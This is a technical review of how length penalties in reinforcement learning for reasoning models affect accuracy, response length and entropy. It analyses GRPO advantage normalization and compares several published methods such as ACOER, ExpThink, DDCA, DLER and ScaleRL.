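In the main comparison, correct answers earned a brevity bonus with a weight of 0.3. A second weight, $\beta$, applied to the length of wrong answers and was 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The team trained twice with $\beta = 0$ (the correct-only penalty) and once with each other value. The original model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens per response. Each cell below gives accuracy and the average token count, which includes the final answer.

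| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
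| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run looked successful at step 400. With $\beta = 0.01$, responses were 48% shorter than the original model's and accuracy was only one point lower. By step 600, the same run had lost another 12 points of accuracy, and it ended at 65.8% accuracy with a response length of 901 tokens. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have missed the collapse, which is a reason for caution about methods tested over short runs, such as GRPO-λ, whose reported stability covers 100 steps.

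None of the collapsed runs recovered, probably because long solutions had become too rare in the rollouts for GRPO to reinforce.

The first run with $\beta = 0$, which Lee and colleagues call stable, may also have been collapsing, only more slowly and starting with the hardest problems. By step 1,200 it had fallen from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench. A run with a uniform length penalty, which collapsed to 68.0% on MATH500, scored almost the same on OlympiadBench, at 32.5%. The first run had also lost 3.4 points on MATH500 in its last 200 steps.

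### Why a tiny penalty can act at full strength

Lee and colleagues explain the collapses with $\beta$ above zero partly through groups in which every answer is wrong. If a wrong answer of length $\ell_i$ earns $-\beta\ell_i$, its advantage in such a group is

$$A_i = \frac{-\beta\ell_i + \beta\,\text{mean}(\ell)}{\beta\,\text{std}(\ell)} = -\frac{\ell_i - \text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}$$

The weight cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 gives exactly the same advantages as a penalty of 0.3.

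*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when rewards depend only on whether an answer is right, the size of a group's update is proportional to the spread of its rewards, so the update is largest when half the answers are right. A group whose answers are all wrong would otherwise have no effect, but even a very small length penalty gives it a normal-sized update based only on length.

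Lee and colleagues also claim that the advantages diverge to infinity as the lengths become more alike. This is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps them bounded. In a group of 16, an advantage can be at most $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and only when the other 15 rewards are identical. The team's proof considers a group of two, where the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the lengths are equal. The proof lets the standard deviation shrink to zero while the difference in length stays fixed, but with two responses the standard deviation is always half the difference. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) correctly states that with two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

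The advantage's sensitivity to each token can grow without limit. Ten extra tokens lower an advantage by 0.01 if the lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, but by 1 if the standard deviation is 10 tokens. The advantages themselves don't explode, but, as with Kimi k1.5's penalty, the pressure doesn't ease as responses become uniform in length.

Even this has a limit in practice, because implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the constant is 0.0001, $\beta$ is 0.01 and the team divides length by the 8,192-token maximum. An all-wrong group keeps 92% of its full advantages if its response lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, but only 11% if the standard deviation is 10 tokens.

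The weight still matters in groups with both right and wrong answers, where correctness determines most of the spread. At a solve rate of 70%, the standard deviation is about 0.46. With $\beta = 0.01$, wrong answers of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens differ in advantage by only 0.01, while right and wrong answers differ by about 2.2. Lee and colleagues argue that this slight pressure adds up over thousands of steps. But the brevity bonus for right answers is 30 times as strong in the same groups, so the 0.01 weight probably makes little difference there.

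The explanation therefore depends on how often all-wrong groups occur. The team calculates that a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails all 16 attempts in 2.8% of groups. With a 70% chance, this practically never happens. A real training set has problems of more varied difficulty, and any problem far beyond the model's ability will produce an all-wrong group every time.

### The same cancellation among right answers

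Groups in which every answer is right behave the same way. With the correct-only penalty, each right answer earns $1 + \alpha(1 - \ell_i/L)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the brevity bonus and $L$ is the maximum length. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $\alpha$ and $L$. The advantage is again the number of standard deviations by which a response is shorter than average. *APR* (2026), which presents a method that penalizes only the text written after a model first reaches its answer, gives the same derivation and concludes that adjusting the weight may do little in these groups.

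When the model is accurate, all-correct groups are far more common than all-wrong ones. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 19% of groups. At 98%, it does so in 72% of groups. Qwen3-1.7B started at 88.8% on MATH500, so if its training problems were about as hard, many groups would have trained it only to be brief, and at full strength.

The change is gradual as the share of right answers in a group approaches 100%. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when most answers are right, a right answer of above-average length can get a negative advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right under the correct-only penalty, with an average length of 4,096 tokens. The mean reward is then 1.08, and training discourages right answers longer than about 6,060 tokens because they earn less than the mean. If only eight answers were right,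 the mean would be 0.58 and every right answer would have a positive advantage.

This can explain how a correct-only penalty leads to collapse. On easy problems, training keeps favouring the shortest responses, however short they already are. This preference for short responses carries over to harder problems, where the model starts to leave out necessary steps. Wrong answers on those problems should push it back towards longer responses, but only if it still samples longer solutions that are correct. How soon collapse happens could depend on chance, which would fit the different results of the two runs with $\beta = 0$. Lee and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though theirs again relies on advantages diverging.

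One remedy is to discard groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, as DAPO does. APR uses this filter so that the length penalty's weight remains a useful setting. But the filter also removes the all-right groups, where shorter answers are least likely to reduce accuracy. At their strictest threshold, Zhang and colleagues instead train for brevity only in those groups.

### The direction of the wrong-answer penalty

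The published formulas do not match the explanation of collapse through wrong answers. In the proof, a wrong answer loses reward as it gets longer. But for the runs with $\beta$ above zero, Lee and colleagues give the wrong-answer term as $-\beta(1 - \ell/L)$, which rises with length. With $\beta = 0.10$, a wrong answer of 800 tokens earns −0.09 and one of 7,400 tokens earns −0.01. A single typing error is unlikely, because the same term appears in the main text and in the appendix, where they write it out for all three weights.

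The appendix also gives formulas for other designs. In the table, $\ell$ is the number of thinking tokens, $n$ is the total number of tokens, and results are for MATH500 at step 1,200 unless noted.

| Design | Right answer | Wrong answer | Effect of length on a wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | None | 88.8% / 4,091 (step 1,000) |
| Correct-only penalty | $1 + 0.3(1-\ell/L)$ | $0$ | None | 84.4% / 2,255 and 59.6% / 591 |
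| β = 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 | $1 + 0.3(1-\ell/L)$ | $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$ | Raises reward | 61.8–66.2% / 901–1,453 |
| Uniform penalty | $1 - 0.3\,\ell/L$ | $-0.3\,\ell/L$ | Lowers reward | 68.0% / 561 |
| GRPO-LEAD | $e^{-\ell/L}$ | $-1$ | None | 55.8% / 1,005 |
| ReCut | $1/n$ | $-1/n$ | Raises reward | 65.6% / 943 |

If the team trained with these formulas, the runs with $\beta$ above zero collapsed even though the reward encouraged *longer* wrong answers, so the wrong-answer term is very unlikely to have caused the collapse. The timing is consistent with this. The run with the largest $\beta$, which would have encouraged long wrong answers most strongly in mixed groups, collapsed last. The run with $\beta = 0.01$ collapsed at about the same time as the second run with $\beta = 0$. Lee and colleagues attribute the order to fluctuations early in training, and with one run per weight they could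 be right.

Alternatively, the code may have used the $-\beta\ell$ from the proof, and the paper may have printed the wrong formulas. The sensitivity test would then support the paper's explanation, but GRPO-LEAD would still be an exception. As listed, it is a correct-only penalty, because it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, yet it collapsed to the lowest accuracy in the table.

All the collapsed designs reward shorter right answers. Training for correctness alone does not reward them, and it shortened responses by 26% with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding shorter right answers therefore seems to be enough to cause collapse, and it is unclear from these experiments how much pressure to shorten wrong answers adds. Avoiding penalties on long wrong answers is still sensible, since the derivation holds for a reward of $-\beta\ell$. Yuan and colleagues also avoided the worst of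 the collapse in their logic runs by applying Kimi's penalty only to right answers.

Another weakness is that the number of runs is unclear. Lee and colleagues report that all 8 methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with 1 of 6 others. These add up to 14 methods, but the study has 11 designs and the appendix lists formulas for only 9. The team may have counted repeated runs. The text also gives 55.2% accuracy and 1,119 tokens for $\beta = 0.05$, which matches no checkpoint in the main comparison. If GRPO-LEAD was counted once among the 8 but belongs with the correct-only methods, the collapse counts become 7 of 7 and 2 of 7.

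Two runs with the correct-only penalty are too few to estimate how often it fails. The team says it did not do more because each run took about 48 GPU-hours. All the runs used the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Larger models might collapse later, or not at all.

The study found a possible warning sign of collapse in the share of groups whose responses all received the same reward. In collapsing runs, this share rose above 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%. This fits poorly with the idea of explosive updates, because such groups contribute nothing to the update. Still, training software can easily track the share, and a developer who saw it rise could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

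### ACOER: a moving budget and an adjustable weight

Lee and colleagues propose ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward) to prevent both kinds of collapse. Wrong answers get no length term. A right answer at training step $t$ earns

$$r = 1 + \alpha_t\,\frac{\log\left(1 + 5(1 - \ell/B_t)\right)}{\log 6}$$

where $B_t$ is a length budget and $\alpha_t$ is the weight. The budget is 85% of the recent average length of right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The bonus is zero at the budget and grows as the response gets shorter, but each further saving adds less.

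The weight starts at 0.02 and stays there for 200 steps. It then grows by 2% per step as long as accuracy has not dropped by 2 points or more over a window of 100 steps. If accuracy has dropped that much, the weight shrinks by 5% per step. The weight always stays between 0.01 and 0.5. At 2% per step, it takes about 160 steps to grow from 0.02 to 0.5, so it could reach its maximum by about step 360.

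The formula is undefined once a response is more than 20% over the budget, because the logarithm's argument is then zero or negative. Since the budget is 85% of the average, this affects any correct answer more than 2% above average length. The team does not describe how the code handles these responses. The adjustable weight also cancels in groups where every answer is correct, for the same reason a fixed weight does. ACOER can therefore reduce the pressure in mixed groups when accuracy falls, but hardly at all in the all-correct groups that probably produce much of it.

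Even so, the results are good. Each cell shows accuracy and average token count, measured at step 1,200 for ACOER and step 1,000 for training on correctness alone.

| Benchmark | Original model | Correctness only | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 4,091 | 88.4% / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 77.6% / 6,277 | 78.1% / 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 33.3% / 11,836 | 36.7% / 8,922 |
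| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 56.2% / 7,982 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

On MATH500, ACOER's responses were about as short as those of the first run with the fixed correct-only penalty. On the hard problems in OlympiadBench, ACOER matched the original model's score, while the run with the fixed penalty lost 22 points.

On level 5, the hardest in MATH500, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% while responses shrank from 8,404 tokens to 3,986. That is five fewer correct answers out of 134. The reported gains at levels 2, 3 and 4 are one problem each. The drop on level 5 may be chance, since accuracy rose by 1.7 points on MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 hard problems from the same source. The team warns that reliably detecting a difference of one or two points would take about 2,000 problems.

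The bigger uncertainty is whether ACOER would stay stable in a second run. The fixed correct-only penalty also looked stable on MATH500 in one run but collapsed in the other. A method that collapses in half of its runs has a 50% chance of looking stable in a single run.

### A fast collapse in ExpThink

Lee and colleagues argue that penalties with a fixed step, such as a lower reward above some length, cannot cause collapse because the reward is flat on either side of the step. *ExpThink* provides a counterexample. It tracks the shortest correct answer so far to each problem. A correct answer within 10% of that length gets a reward of 1, a longer correct answer gets less, and a wrong answer gets 0.

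ExpThink normally sets the reduced reward to 0.5. When it set this reward to 0 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the average response length fell from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 by step 100. Accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from about 55% to below 35%. The reward was flat almost everywhere, but it still favoured short answers.

| Reward for a longer right answer | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.0% / 4,636 | 27.9% / 12,019 |
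| 0 | 43.6% / 314 | 7.9% / 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% / 651 | 16.9% / 2,781 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% / 1,417 | 28.8% / 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% / 2,343 | 35.8% / 7,557 |

At one point, the team attributes the collapse to the lack of a penalty for short, wrong answers, but wrong answers earn 0 at every setting in the table. The settings differ in the reward for a correct answer that is longer than the record. Suppose working a problem through is right 90% of the time but always exceeds the record, while guessing stays under it. If a correct answer over the record earns 0, guessing earns more on average as long as it is sometimes right. If it earns 0.5, guessing has to be right more than 45% of the time to earn more, and if it earns 0.7, more than 63% of the time.

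The zero setting turns the record into a hard token limit that can only decrease. When every correct answer in a group exceeds that limit, the group provides no training signal.

This collapse happened without the cancellation described above. ExpThink divides advantages by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation, so the size of the discount still matters when every answer is correct. The team also tested GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, with the reduced reward set to 0.5. That run reached similar accuracy on AMC 2023 without collapsing, and its responses levelled off at about 4,600 tokens in training, compared with 2,600 for the full method. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse, though it can make collapse more likely.

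The team started the 0.3 and 0.7 runs from checkpoints at steps 100 and 230, so their rows are less comparable. The 0 and 0.5 runs both started from the beginning and can be compared more directly.

With the normal setting, accuracy dipped around steps 100 to 150, when the targets tightened fastest, and then recovered. The partial reward for long right answers probably helped, because it kept the model from losing the responses it needed to return to. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 66% shorter and its accuracy rose by a relative 4.5%.

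Some of that gain comes from the test limit of 16,384 tokens, which many of the original model's responses to hard problems hit without reaching a correct answer. When the team sorted MATH500 problems by the length of the original responses, accuracy on the longest fifth rose from 41% to 52%. On the next-longest fifth, where fewer responses would have hit the limit, it fell from 87% to 80%. Shortening apparently helped the model finish within the limit on some problems but led to wrong answers on others where the longer response would have fit.

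A model can give very short responses without collapsing. ExpThink training cut Qwen3-8B's average response on MATH500 from 5,315 tokens to 756, while its score rose from 93.0% to 94.2%. Lee and colleagues' model with the uniform penalty used 561 tokens and scored 68.0%. A larger model can evidently do more with a similar number of tokens, so developers need to track accuracy as well as length, preferably on problems hard enough to show the damage.

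### Right answers compared with wrong ones

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give a different explanation for the harm done by length penalties. They consider a reward of $1 - \gamma\ell$ for right answers, where $\gamma$ is the penalty per token, and zero for wrong ones. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right, with an average length of $\bar\ell$, the advantage of a right answer before any division is

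$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar\ell\right)$$

A fair comparison would set the answer's length against $\bar\ell$, the average length of right answers. The formula uses only a fraction of that average, because it counts wrong answers as zero when taking the mean. If two of eight answers are right and average 5,000 tokens, the baseline is 1,250 tokens, and both right answers count as too long. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline and expect it to do the most harm on hard problems, where few answers are right.

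The algebra is correct, but the consequences are milder than suggested. Suppose the two right answers take 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0.80 and 0.70, and their advantages are +0.61 and +0.51, compared with +0.75 each without a penalty. The advantages differ by 0.10, as they would if the team compared right answers only with each other. Dilution therefore reduces the reward for being right but does not strengthen the preference for shorter answers.

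GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which undoes nearly all of this dilution. The advantages become +1.88 and +1.57, which average +1.73, the same as without a penalty. Dilution should matter mainly for algorithms that skip this division, such as Peng and colleagues' method.

Their second explanation is more convincing. A fixed penalty reduces the reward more on hard problems because correct answers to them are longer, while answers to easy problems may still have room to be shortened. Their method, DDCA (Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage), addresses both issues. It calculates separate advantages for correctness and length, compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other, and multiplies the length advantage by the share of correct answers in the group.

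Separating the two advantages also prevents the cancellation that occurs in GRPO, so the developer controls how much length matters even when every answer is right. With a length weight of 0.2, a response one standard deviation shorter than average gets an advantage of about +0.05 in a group of eight right answers. A right answer in a group where half the answers are right gets +0.57.

Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on the same 2,470 competition problems that Hou and colleagues used for ThinkPrune. The linear-penalty run in the table uses standard GRPO. The run without a penalty uses RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and, like DDCA, does not divide by the standard deviation.

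| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.9% / 1,700 | 90.1% / 3,093 | 81.7% / 4,993 | 31.1% / 8,301 |
| No length penalty | 87.2% / 1,424 | 89.5% / 2,843 | 82.3% / 4,468 | 30.8% / 7,994 |
| Linear penalty | 77.2% / 224 | 89.1% / 2,036 | 79.4% / 3,226 | 27.5% / 6,437 |
| DDCA | 86.9% / 672 | 88.8% / 2,082 | 83.2% / 3,515 | 29.8% / 6,109 |

The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest test, where responses shrank by 87% and accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Dilution cannot easily explain this, since it should be negligible when nearly all answers are right. The cancellation in groups where every answer is right fits better, because it makes the pressure to shorten strongest on the problems the model finds easiest. With DDCA, responses on GSM8K were three times as long as with the linear penalty, and accuracy stayed at its original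 level.

Peng and colleagues also tested DDCA on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with each part removed in turn. The full method scored 26.5% on AIME 2025 with 9,616 tokens. Without the scaling by solve rate, accuracy fell to 21.9%, the same as before training, and responses shortened to 8,992 tokens. With the scaling kept but right answers again compared with the whole group, accuracy was 25.4% and responses were longer, at 11,111 tokens. If dilution made the length penalty too harsh, these responses should have been shorter than the full method's. The scaling seems to protect accuracy on hard problems, as it did for Apriel-Reasoner, while comparing right answers only with each other mostly helps to shorten them. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the scaling's 4.6-point benefit is equivalent to between one and two problems.

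## Length penalties and the loss of exploration

A length penalty can lower accuracy without causing a collapse. It may remove reasoning the model needs, or it may reduce exploration, so that the model settles on its current methods before finding better ones. A looser limit would help in the first case. In the second, the developer would need to preserve variety in training, but responses could stay short.

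### JustRL's penalty near the limit

The main evidence for lost exploration comes from *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025). The team trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with ordinary GRPO, fixed settings and no length penalty. Responses could run to 15,000 tokens, but the average fell from about 8,000 to between 4,000 and 5,000 within 1,000 steps and stayed there. A second run added DAPO's penalty on the last 4,000 tokens before the limit. A third also added a more lenient answer checker, meant to avoid marking right answers wrong. Both extra runs lasted more than 3,000 steps.

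| Run | AIME 2024 accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 55% | 1.2–1.4 |
| Penalty on the last 4,000 tokens | 50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Penalty and lenient checker | 45% | 0.5–0.6 |

The accuracy curves separated only after about 2,000 steps. Lee and colleagues' collapse study stopped at 1,200 steps, and many other experiments are much shorter, so they could miss an effect like this.

He and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the model settle on shorter responses before it had explored what works. Their comparison tracks accuracy and entropy but not length, so it doesn't show whether the penalized model wrote less. The penalty would have started at about 11,000 tokens, more than twice the average response, so only unusually long responses lost reward directly. The penalty is therefore less likely to have cut needed reasoning across the board, although AIME problems are the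 kind most likely to need long responses.

The accuracy gap is also less certain than the entropy gap. The team ran each setting once, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The unpenalized model reached 58% on one training curve and 52.6% in the final evaluation, a difference as large as the penalty's apparent effect. The third run scored another 5 points below the second at the same entropy, so entropy alone cannot explain the scores.

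Surprisingly, a penalty on a minority of responses cut entropy by more than half. One possible cause is that DAPO's penalty also applies to wrong answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is long enough to be penalized. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38, however small the penalty. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of falling entropy. The penalty would therefore lower entropy by giving positive advantages to wrong answers on the hardest problems, which also reinforces failed methods. He et al. did not test this explanation.

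### DLER's changes to the training algorithm

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lost accuracy to the training algorithm. The Nvidia team used a hard limit like ThinkPrune's, set at 4,000 tokens, and made three changes to GRPO.

The first was to normalize rewards over the whole batch. The method still subtracts the group's mean, but then uses the mean and standard deviation of all the results in the batch:

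$$A_i = \frac{d_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(d)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(d)}, \qquad d_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Under ordinary GRPO, the only success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, while each success in a group where half the responses succeed gets +1. Before the batch-wise division, these values are 0.94 and 0.50, so the lone success counts for less than twice as much as a success in the half-successful group, instead of nearly four times as much. This matters under a tight length limit, because a lone success may be the response that happened to finish in time.

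Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the length limit increases the variance of the rewards and that this biases GRPO's advantages. They measured a variance of 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. However, the last step of their proof is wrong, because they treat a factor as growing with the spread of the rewards when it shrinks under their own formula. The case for batch-wise normalization therefore depends on the experiments.

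The second change was DAPO's higher clipping threshold, which lets an update raise a token's probability by up to 28% instead of 20%. A token with a probability of 1% could then reach 50% in 16 updates instead of 22. The threshold affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "thus", which the model uses to change direction or take the next step.

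The third change was dynamic sampling, which replaces groups with identical rewards. At the start of training, nearly half the groups received no reward, mostly because every response exceeded the limit. Later, nearly 40% of groups contained only successful responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that training on these easy groups made the model too brief. But under a plain token limit, every response in such a group has zero advantage, so the benefit more likely comes from filling the batch with informative groups, which makes each update less noisy.

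The team added the changes one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter R1 model:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Entropy | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Keeps falling | Not reported | Falls |
| With batch-wise normalization | About 3 points above GRPO | Collapses | Falls |
| With higher clipping as well | Not reported | Falls, then rises | Levels off near 2,000 tokens |
| With dynamic sampling as well | Back to the original level | Falls, then rises | Falls, then grows towards the limit |

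Raising the clipping threshold restored entropy, but the published results do not show how much accuracy it restored by itself. JustRL already used the same clipping threshold, and entropy still fell under the penalty, so a higher threshold is not always enough to maintain entropy.

The full method gave these results, in tests that allowed 32,000 tokens per response:

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average tokens |
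|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 84.3% | 29.8% | 44.1% | 51.7% | 10,499 |
| 1.5B, DLER | 87.0% | 34.4% | 48.3% | 56.7% | 2,466 |
| 7B, original | 93.6% | 55.4% | 58.2% | 68.0% | 7,747 |
| 7B, DLER | 94.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 2,405 |

Much of the removed text came from incorrect responses. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct responses shrank from an average of 245 reasoning steps to 108, and its incorrect ones from 736 to 131.

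The team also used the new algorithm with other length rewards, including the target-length reward of Liu, Zhou and colleagues. That combination produced higher accuracy than the models Liu, Zhou and colleagues had released, with similar or shorter responses. With the same algorithm, the different rewards mostly traded accuracy against length. This is good evidence that a weak algorithm can make a length penalty look worse than it is.

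### What DLER did not recover

DLER restored the accuracy that its models had before training, which is an easier standard than JustRL's. JustRL compared its penalized model with one trained for the same purpose without a penalty, while DLER includes no run of its algorithm without a length penalty. Both papers trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 34.4% on AIME 2024 with DLER and 52.6% with JustRL's unpenalized training. Even JustRL's penalized run reached about 50%. JustRL used different problems and 4,380 training steps, so the penalty cannot account for the whole difference. But a model can clearly match its original accuracy and still score lower than it would have without the penalty.

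DLER's results with repeated attempts also suggest a loss of variety. The table shows pass@k, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in k attempts.

| Attempts | Original model | DLER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 83.3% | 75.2% |
| 256 | Not reported | 83.3% |

Liu, Dong and colleagues emphasize time, and DLER does better by that measure. Its 256 parallel attempts took 85 seconds per problem, compared with 221 seconds for the original model's 16. With the same number of attempts, however, the trained model covered fewer problems, even though its token entropy on AIME was slightly higher. This could still reflect a loss of exploration, because a model can vary its wording while repeating the same approach. It also fits the other explanation, that some problems may be solvable only with a long response.

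A stronger model lost some accuracy even in single attempts. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME after training with a 6,000-token limit and an even higher clipping threshold, while its average accuracy on the other benchmarks rose slightly. Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the public training problems, which may be too easy for this model. They recovered the AIME score by taking only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them down to 70%, and adding them to the original model. This also lengthened AIME responses from 3,867 to 5,013 tokens, so some of the recovery may have come from restoring useful reasoning.

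### Interrupting the model instead

A developer can also control length without a penalty by interrupting the model's reasoning, which applies budget forcing during training. When time runs out, the system adds a sentence saying so and lets the model write a final answer. An interrupted response earns the full reward if the answer is right, whereas a truncated one earns nothing. Training still favors finishing in time, because interrupted reasoning is more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

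*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared interrupting long reasoning with penalizing length on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its training recipe, ScaleRL, interrupted reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, so that the model would not adapt to one exact length, and left 2,000 tokens for the answer. The alternative applied a length penalty only to correct answers, starting at 12,000 tokens and growing to a full point at 14,000. Before the penalty, correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer of 13,000 tokens earned 0.5.

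Each run used 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 problems kept out of training and fitted a curve to estimate the ceiling at which accuracy would stop improving. Replacing interruptions with the penalty did not improve performance. The estimated ceilings of all the variants in these experiments were within about 0.02 of one another, which was the margin of error the team calculated from three repeated runs.

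Both runs in the comparison had some length control, so they do not show that it is harmless. In another experiment, raising the generation budget from 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the estimated ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. The training algorithm stayed the same, so the smaller budget had evidently limited what the model could learn. This supports the view that long reasoning is sometimes necessary, although a larger budget also gives the model more room to explore.

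ScaleRL tested some of DLER's other claims. Dropping groups with identical rewards raised the performance ceiling, and so did choosing the right clipping threshold in a DAPO-style algorithm. Normalizing advantages by group, by batch or not at all made little difference. A tight length limit may change this, but in *ExpThink*, GRPO's normalization also gave similar accuracy, though with longer responses.

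Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when 10–15% of responses were cut off at the length limit, partly because fewer useful responses remained in each batch. DLER started with a much higher share of truncated responses, but dynamic sampling refilled its batches, and that share would have dropped as responses got shorter.

### Entropy as a cause or a symptom

Low entropy accompanies length pressure in several experiments, but it may not be why accuracy falls. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) find in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* that many high-entropy tokens are connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus". A model that drops a redundant check also drops the high-entropy tokens in it, so average entropy can fall even if the model loses nothing useful.

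*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) reports that doubling the weight of a repetition penalty shortened responses and made entropy fall faster, but accuracy was nearly identical. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues found that runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses had almost the same entropy at each step, but the larger batch gave much better results on other benchmarks.

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, come closer to testing entropy as a cause. They found that a heavier length penalty consistently lowered entropy. To counter this, they added an entropy bonus (a term in the training objective that rewards varied token choices) and made it five times as strong on problems with below-average accuracy. Their length penalty compares each right answer with the shortest right answer so far. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model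 on AIME 2024:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.6% | 10,382 | 80.0% |
| Group-based length penalty | 50.2% | 9,517 | 76.7% |
| New penalty with entropy bonus | 53.8% | 6,824 | 80.0% |

The model with the bonus was more accurate and much briefer, so responses could be shortened without losing accuracy. But the last two rows differ in both the penalty and the bonus, and no run used the new penalty alone. The drop in the last column is one problem out of 30. The published schedule for the bonus also turns negative halfway through training, so if the team used that formula, the bonus would have pushed entropy down from then on instead of maintaining exploration. Doubling the length penalty with the bonus still in place reduced accuracy to 51.7%, so the bonus did not remove the trade-off between length and accuracy.

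Zhu, Gao and colleagues instead separate the two aims. They first shorten responses by training only on right answers, then sample more randomly and reward mainly correctness. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME responses shrank from 14,108 tokens to 4,094, and its accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 3.4 points. An exploration phase can evidently follow compression without making responses long again, but it did not fully restore the larger model's AIME accuracy.

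### How far the results conflict

The conclusions of JustRL, DLER and ScaleRL conflict less than they seem to. JustRL's penalty probably gave shorter wrong answers a higher reward than longer ones. DLER's limit gave all wrong answers the same reward, and ScaleRL's penalty applied only to correct answers. If rewarding shorter wrong answers lowered entropy in JustRL, the other two methods would have avoided this effect by design. Repeating JustRL's experiment with a penalty only on correct answers would be a simple way to check.

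The length of training matters too. DLER stopped after 450 steps, and JustRL's curves separated after 2,000, but DLER's batches were four times as large. Measured in rollouts, the two points are close, at about 3.7 million for DLER and 4.1 million for JustRL. DLER may therefore have stopped just before a similar loss would have appeared. ScaleRL's runs used much more computing time, but its penalty was mild and its model was larger.

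To separate the two explanations, a developer could take the penalized JustRL model at about step 2,000 and continue training it in four ways:

| | Entropy kept at 0.5–0.6 | Entropy restored to 1.2–1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty kept | Comparison run | Accuracy recovers if exploration was missing |
| Penalty removed | Accuracy recovers if long reasoning was missing | Accuracy recovers in either case |

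The run in the upper right would have to keep its responses as short as the comparison run's, because otherwise a gain in accuracy could come from the extra reasoning. This might require a stronger length penalty, since entropy bonuses tend to lengthen responses. The run in the lower left would need active control to keep entropy low after the penalty is removed.

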